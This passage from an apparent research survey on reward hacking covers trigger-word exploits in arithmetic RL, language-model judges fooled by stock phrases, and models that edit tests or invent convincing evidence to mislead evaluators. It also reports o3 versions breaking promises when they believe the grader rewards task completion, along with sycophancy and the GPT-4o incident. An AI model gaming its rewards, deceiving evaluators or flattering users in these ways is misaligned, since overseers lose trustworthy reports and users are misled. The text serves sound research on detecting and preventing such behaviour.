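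| Spike detection | True rewards vary smoothly, and errors stand out | Fails for smoothly varying bias, but can find isolated mistakes |
| Limit on loss from a single choice | The bias has a limited spread | Holds: the loss is at most the spread |
| Limit on loss over many steps | Each reward is off by at most ε | Holds: the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is uninformative for large errors |

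## What happens when a model is trained against systematic errors?

Worst-case results can't predict whether a particular model will find a particular error in its evaluator. Testing this requires the true rewards, which developers rarely have. Egashira and colleagues therefore trained language models on arithmetic, where a program can check every answer perfectly, and deliberately added errors to the checker.

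### A perfect checker with errors added

The problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four answers per question. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker.

The added errors were either random, as defined earlier, or systematic, meaning they depended on the question and the model's answer. For example, a checker with a systematic error might pass any answer that contains a certain word. This is a very pure case of evaluator bias because the model cannot tamper with the checker.

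Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes by what happens to true accuracy:

- *Ideal*: the checker makes almost no errors throughout training, and accuracy rises as far as it can.
- *Delayed*: accuracy stays below the ideal curve but eventually reaches a similar level.
- *Plateau*: accuracy rises but levels off well below the ideal.
- *Collapse*: accuracy eventually falls, usually to a very low level.

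After training, they tested the models on 500 new questions:

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Fails right answers that don't use that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
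| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When half of OLMo's right answers were randomly marked wrong, it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps, which are too few to tell whether it would have caught up.

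A model can get around a systematic false negative by changing how it writes. In an extreme test, the checker failed every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. But if a checker fails every answer in a subject, the model can't learn anything about that subject.

Systematic false positives did far more damage. Models rewarded for "Certainly" began their answers with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, but those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and gave an arbitrary number as its output.

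In both cases, learning stops once every answer contains the word, because GRPO and its variants learn from differences in reward between answers. Accuracy then stays near the level the new habit allows. The "Certainly" habit left Qwen's abilities largely intact. The model solved 90.0% of questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect checker. After training with "python", it solved only 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

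The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word did so much more harm than the other, Egashira and colleagues measured whether the answers that contain a trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. Each answer y has a true advantage A*(y), which is its true reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger t is the average of this quantity over S_t, the set of answers that contain t:

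C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over all y in S_t

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to a question. The right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. A phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −1.

They then trained OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. All of the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. These four illustrate the pattern:

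| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When rewarded for "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over and never gave an answer. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Even rare ones spread because the model picked them up along with correct working. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded, and the model learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

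Egashira and colleagues say such phrases fade because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. This explanation seems incomplete, because the faulty checker gives full marks to every answer that contains the phrase, which should make it more common. Timing probably matters, because the phrase's advantage shrinks as the model improves. When honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, using the phrase earns 0.8 more reward on average than an honest attempt. At 90%, it earns only 0.1 more. A rare phrase may not spread before most of this advantage is gone.

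A similar calculation explains what happened when the trigger worked only some of the time. Nearly all "python" answers are wrong, so if the checker passes them with probability f, they earn about f on average. Honest attempts earn more once their accuracy exceeds f, which is impossible at f = 1. At f = 0.8, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100, and at f = 0.5, the models never exploited the trigger. Gupta and Joshi attribute the f = 0.5 result to a low conditional advantage, but changing f doesn't affect conditional advantage, which depends only on true rewards.

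For the error to affect training, a model also has to produce the trigger at least once. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. In a different test, where the checker accepted nearly correct answers, it did worse than the other models. It could already give such answers, so its accuracy collapsed at all but the strictest tolerance.

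### Why a narrower tolerance did more harm

The models did worse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, even though this halves the range of wrong answers that pass. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards overestimates or underestimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 5. If the checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 works best and succeeds 95% of the time. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 succeeds 48% of the time and aiming at 105 succeeds 68% of the time, so the model earns the most reward by aiming too high.

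Error rates measured before training would therefore rank these two checkers in the wrong order. They also wouldn't reveal the danger of "python". If an untrained model seldom writes the word, the checker is almost perfect at first and its Youden index is close to 1. By the end of training, nearly every wrong answer passes and the index is close to 0. The theory that a checker's errors only slow learning when the index is positive assumes that error rates stay fixed.

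### Checkers that came with their own errors

Rewarding the word "python" is an artificial error, so it matters whether the errors of real checkers have similar effects. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. In their survey, plateaus and collapses occurred mainly with exploitable errors.

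Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly make the less harmful kind of error, rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on a strong model's answers. More than 99% of the answers that passed were right, but the checkers rejected about 14% of all right answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) attributes most such rejections to a trailing full stop or line break. Gupta and Joshi report that Xin also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, a tolerance much like the one in the arithmetic experiment.

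These rejections still hurt performance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

Language models that act as checkers are more flexible than rule-based checkers but easier to fool. Huang and colleagues let a small language model reconsider the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then trained the small model specifically to check answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the model it was checking learned to fool it, and the best score was only 55.6. A checker that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not have this problem.

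A model trained against a judge with systematic errors can stop doing its task entirely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. Such phrases were easy to produce, and the judge, a much larger language model, kept rewarding them even though the answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments.

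Whether a model finds such an error can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Overall accuracy is still somewhat useful. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the trained model worse, while judges with at least 92% improved it. Developers should probably reject a very inaccurate judge without further tests, but they can't assume that the more accurate of two good judges is safer. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

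### Wrong programs that earned rewards without much harm

False positives don't always make a model less capable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B using the original tests and another using a separate set of about a hundred tests per task.

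The model copy trained with the weaker tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training. On new tasks scored with the larger test set, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. Inspection found that about 48% of the false positives were programs that were actually wrong. In most other cases, the error came from the larger test set or the way it was run.

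Zhang's explanation is that training only selected among mistakes the model already made. The untrained model produced the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewarded programs did not grow during training. When a right and a wrong program for the same task both pass, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor the wrong one. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task is unlikely to pass the tests on another, whereas a model can put "Certainly" in every answer.

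The result is less reassuring than it looks because training improved both copies by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, which left little improvement for weak tests to reduce. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps and makes no claim about larger models or much longer training. Results from two other model families were similar.

Gupta and Joshi describe a contrasting case in which models could exploit a checker's errors with a single shortcut. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. Some models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

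### A judge that likes self-praise

In the trigger-word experiments, the trigger earned full marks regardless of quality. The house robot's owner instead adds a bonus for hidden dust to an otherwise accurate score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a bias of this form in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on the scores of a language-model judge that rated answers against written criteria. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature. The four features were certain words, a certain format, blessings, and praise of the answer itself.

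Each bias was tested on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. The model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of bias and task, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never exploited the preference for blessings on instruction-following tasks or the preference for a format on medical questions.

The model began exploiting a feature sooner when the feature was more closely associated with successful answers early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. In instruction-following, the model exploited the preference for certain words (odds ratio 1.09) from step 116, the preference for a format (0.86) from step 301, and the preference for self-praise (0.53) from step 478. In medicine, exploitation began at steps 68, 91 and 460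 for features with odds ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57, respectively.

The odds ratio measures much the same thing as conditional advantage, but here a negative association with success delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Egashira and colleagues planned only 300 steps for their phrase experiments, and some runs ended earlier, so some of the rare phrases that seemed harmless might have spread with more training.

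The model could have earned points for quality as well as the self-praise bonus by giving good medical advice and then praising itself. Yet after training with the bonus, it scored 36.1 on the medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training. A bias can evidently do harm even when the evaluator still rewards good work.

Judges can also cause this kind of problem without an added bonus. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on the scores of either a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time, or a strong judge, which agreed 92% of the time. By the panel's standard, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving. But the panel used the same written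 criteria, and a more accurate judge can't correct criteria that leave out something important. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges without those criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in this research. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide part of one. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

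(1 − q) · dp/dt − p · dq/dt

The share of correct answers falls whenever p · dq/dt is larger than (1 − q) · dp/dt, where p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For example, if p rises from 50% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the observed reward rises by 20 percentage points, but the share of correct answers drops from 45% to 35%.

Two effects can make q grow. First, the larger q already is, the more it contributes to each update, so exploitation can reinforce itself. Second, the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour wrong answers that pass, as when a model learns a trigger phrase along with correct working. The second effect can also make q shrink. The equations describe plain gradient ascent without GRPO's normalisation, so they don't fully cover the experiments above.

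Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from a training record containing only questions, answers and the verifier's verdicts whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. This is the same kind of argument as the one about mirror worlds in the No Free Lunch theorem.

People who read the answers can still notice problems because they know things that aren't in the record, and so can language models. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI agent Wang and colleagues built to read training logs flagged all six runs that involved exploitation, without being told what the judge was biased towards.

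### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

The models in these experiments could have found errors by trial and error. A more capable model might reason about how its grader works and look for answers the grader would score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They point out that normal tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want.

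They therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos, according to which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read that the preferences were the other way round. For some style f, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

grader gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (how often it uses f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

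A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Contrasting the two beliefs matters because a model told only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. Other versions replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

As a check on the method, the grader gap was larger in two models after they had been trained to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that cheated by editing its tests. Its average grader gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap for Kimi K2.5, the other model trained to cheat, rose only from 2 to 15.

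Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives detailed results for a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

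| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task done and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader wants honesty and leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far less honest when it believed the grader didn't. A developer who tested it only in the first condition would have thought training had improved it.

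The trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. It was also weaker on some sets of tasks than others. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

These experiments didn't test whether reward-seeking models find more errors in their graders. If they do, a trigger's rarity would offer less protection. A model that never writes "python" by chance might start if it inferred that the grader rewards the word.

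### From checkers to human evaluators

Human evaluators are unlikely to keep rewarding a page of repeated instructions or an empty answer, so we can learn little about them from the most extreme collapses. The experiments are more informative about errors that people don't notice, such as a mistake in a plausible argument.

People may also miss such a mistake only some of the time. As with the unreliable "python" trigger, exploiting the bias then earns more reward only while honest work succeeds less often than the trick. Suppose evaluators accept a plausible wrong answer 60% of the time and always accept a right one. A model that can solve 80% of the problems gets more reward by solving them, but one that can solve only 30% gets more by giving plausible wrong answers. This suggests that human bias is most dangerous on hard tasks. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models most readily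 rewrite their tests when legitimate rewards are scarce.

Conditional advantage is harder to use when people rate the answers. Egashira and colleagues could calculate it because they had a perfect checker. If developers calculated it from the ratings of evaluators who overrate confident answers, confidence would seem to go with quality even if it didn't. To avoid this, developers would need a sample of answers whose true quality they had established another way.

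Gupta and Joshi largely leave reward models trained on human judgements out of their survey, but they cite a study of learning from preferences in which the errors depended on features of the items being judged. In some settings, these errors significantly degraded the performance of a leading method for handling noisy preferences, and a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

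## What systematic errors does human feedback contain, and does training exploit them?

Nobody has a perfect way to check human feedback, so researchers usually study the errors in people's judgements separately from how those errors affect training. The arithmetic experiments showed that a model doesn't exploit every error in its rewards.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. A common explanation is that human evaluators reward it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an early study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

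Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this explanation on three public sets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each answer went along with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation, and whether the user's claim was valid. Ties were the most common result:

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Gap in points |
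|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users voting on two models' answers | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets, but this is not evidence of bias because agreement is often the right response. Claims that call for correction are a better test, and the results for these vary by dataset. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

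The preference for flattery therefore varies, so developers could not measure it once and subtract it. It seems to depend on who judges and what they are asked to do, although the datasets also differ in their questions and answers. The comparisons also do not isolate agreement, since an agreeable answer may win for some other reason.

Human feedback can mislead a reward model even when it is correct. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, people will rightly prefer answers that agree with those claims, and the reward model may learn to favor agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

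### Length, style and errors that people don't make

Length bias is hard to isolate for a similar reason. In the output pairs used for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was the longer one 99.3% of the time. Human evaluators picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better by always picking the longer one. Twelve of them later judged pairs in which the lengths were reversed, but this comparison couldn't separate a bias towards length from a response to the content.

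Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, controlled for content more closely. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then rewrite the result back, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but clearly positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The choices of reward models and language-model judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The language-model judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time.

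The reward models had therefore acquired biases that the people in this test mostly lacked. The training data probably explains why. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. These choices may have been correct if lists tend to appear in better answers, but a reward model can still learn to reward the list itself.

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can create a preference for short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested. Some had been trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, and these could prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

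Human comparisons can also reduce a bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model before and after training on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the texts for 19 features, and the study estimated how much each feature added to the score, other things being equal. Harmless texts scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones before this training and 2.09 points higher after it. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the comparisons mostly taught the reward model what its developers intended.

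The trained model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, but it wasn't necessarily wrong on all of them. Where it disagreed both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice only 34% of the time. The labels showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of all pairs, so many of the human choices may have been close calls. Style still had some effect, as the reward model's agreement with people dropped from 74% to 71% when Revel and colleagues rewrote a sample of texts in a different tone.

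### How stable are the preferences people report?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their answers are changed. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of the 20 choices, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it.

Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

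The participants had already made their choices before the swap, so this doesn't mean that 91% of human labels are wrong. In 34.5% of cases, their justification matched the response they had originally picked, and in only 21% did it clearly match the substitute. Most of the other justifications were too vague to match either. The experiment does show that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to check those choices.

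*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested stability more directly by having ten people judge the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If their preferences were fixed and every change were a random error, each judgement would be wrong about 20% of the time, since two judgements agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

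Wu also measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by reversing a random share of the comparisons in HH-RLHF. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for a small model (86 million parameters), while a larger one (2 billion) required 32.6%. But developers usually check how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, and this accuracy fell only slightly. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

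Under the standard choice model, random errors in human feedback can shrink the inferred reward gap between two responses without changing their ranking. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time. If a fifth of their answers are reversed at random, the data will show a preference of 68%, and the inferred reward gap will fall from 1.39 to 0.75. Overall accuracy can also fail to reveal a systematic error about a rare kind of response.

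Wu found that it also matters which pairs contain the errors. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in score changed the small model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, about twice as many as reversing the same number at random. Wu argues that evaluators are also most easily swayed on close pairs. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, not from people.

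Reversing half the labels left them with no information. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than picking one at random, although the top score kept rising as the number of responses grew. The reward model also learned to favour longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. A reward model can evidently develop a length bias even when its labels don't contain one.

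### When does training amplify agreement?

Shapira and colleagues calculated when optimising against a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 for answers that endorse the belief and 0 for answers that correct it, and let E be an average over the model's answers before training. The argument has four steps:

1. In the ideal case, training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(wr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's learned reward, and w is larger when the penalty is weaker.
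2. Rescaling means dividing by Z = E[e^(wr)]. The share of endorsing answers after training is therefore E[A · e^(wr)]/Z.
3. The share before training was E[A]. The change is (E[A · e^(wr)] − E[A] · E[e^(wr)])/Z, which is the covariance of A and e^(wr), divided by Z.
4. Z is positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when this covariance is positive. That happens when endorsing answers have a higher average e^(wr) than correcting ones.

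When w is small, e^(wr) is close to 1 + wr, so comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse the false belief and each scores 0.5 points more than a correction. Training then raises their share to 40% at w = 2 and 83% at w = 6. If the model never endorsed the belief before training, that share would stay at zero.

Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change because e^(wr) gives the highest rewards disproportionately more weight as w grows. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of endorsements score 0 and 10% score 3. Endorsements have the lower average, and at w = 0.5 their share falls from 20% to 17%, so a test with light optimisation would suggest that training reduces sycophancy. At w = 2 their share rises to 58%, because the few high-scoring endorsements receive most of the weight.

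Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

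They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsements scored higher on average, and less common on the rest. This supports the theory's prediction about whether sycophancy would rise or fall. It doesn't show that human raters caused the bias, because reward models can also pick up biases that people don't have.

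Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, since they may hold the misconception the prompt expresses. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this idea, but no one has yet run a controlled test of it.

To counter this, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward r of any answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average of e^(wr) for endorsing answers and m₀ is the average for correcting answers, the penalty is log(m₁/m₀)/w, or zero if that is negative. In the example with a few high-scoring endorsements, the penalty is about 0.86 at w = 2, which brings the share of endorsing answers back down to 20%. They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest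 to what ordinary training would have produced.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was sycophantic before training stays sycophantic. It also requires a detector that reliably recognises both false beliefs and endorsements of them, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy.

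A training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that amplification can be modest. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of language-model judges whose criteria either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

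### When the model writes the answers that people compare

Developers often ask people to compare answers written by the model they are training. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this can amplify a bias the evaluators don't share.

Suppose a house robot happens to play an advert on days when it cleans well and not on days when it cleans badly. Its owner dislikes adverts but prefers the days with a clean floor. These choices don't show whether the owner liked the cleaning or the advert, so a reward model trained on them may reward both.

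Hahm and colleagues created a similar situation by training Qwen2.5-7B to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't whenever a prompt contained the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1 stood in for the human evaluators and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. People who did the same task produced similar figures, 36.05% and 1.31%.

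When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one that didn't mention "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher in 76.9% of such cases. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised it from 20% to 60%. In further tests, best-of-16 selection amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

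The effect depends on the link between bias and quality. Choosing among more answers didn't increase the bias when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, but it raised the bias from 11.0% to 33.2% when the biased answers were only slightly better. An unbiased reward model didn't prevent the increase, because the best available answers still mentioned "AI".

Two other models had no such link between bias and quality. They also became more biased when trained with a reward model based on the skewed comparisons, but much less so. The rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Existing remedies either failed to stop the increase or lost much of the improvement in quality.

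"Alignment tampering" can occur without the model intending to protect its bias, though the name may suggest otherwise. It differs from evaluator bias because the evaluators judged each pair correctly, and the error arose in what the reward model learned from their judgments. Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into their main model and leave open whether strong links of this kind arise in ordinary training.

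### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

The best-known evidence that training can exploit human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests, which was meant to imitate how people check code.

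Evaluators then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. Their approval rose in every case, while the share of correct answers barely changed:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
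|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent about as much time as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the story. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

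Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

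They repeated the experiment with a general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Without the full stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

Wen explained that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other aids, and the evaluators in Wen's own study could read the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

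The original measurements still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's mistakes after the model has been trained, but no longer that this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need. The result is most relevant to tasks that evaluators can't check.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT provides a less controlled example. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

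The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the problem. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

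OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. Part of the problem was that the trial relied on the same kind of user approval as the new reward, so if users overrated flattery, their approval couldn't show that the model had learned to flatter them.

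This incident is good evidence that biased feedback can affect a deployed model, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment separating their effects. The ratings also came from users, who may want reassurance about their own lives and so may reward it more than paid annotators would. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as grounds to block a release.

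### Why biased feedback can still improve a model

Training on human preferences often helps despite their flaws, as it did when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the models the full stories. Their general reward model presumably still had biases, but correct answers became easier to find and support, so answering correctly became a good way to earn the reward. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judged that the answers improved even as the unwanted bias spread.

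The covariance argument explains how this is possible, because it applies to any property of an answer, including its true reward R. If the learned reward is R plus a bias b, light optimisation changes the average true reward by approximately

w × (variance of R + covariance of R and b)

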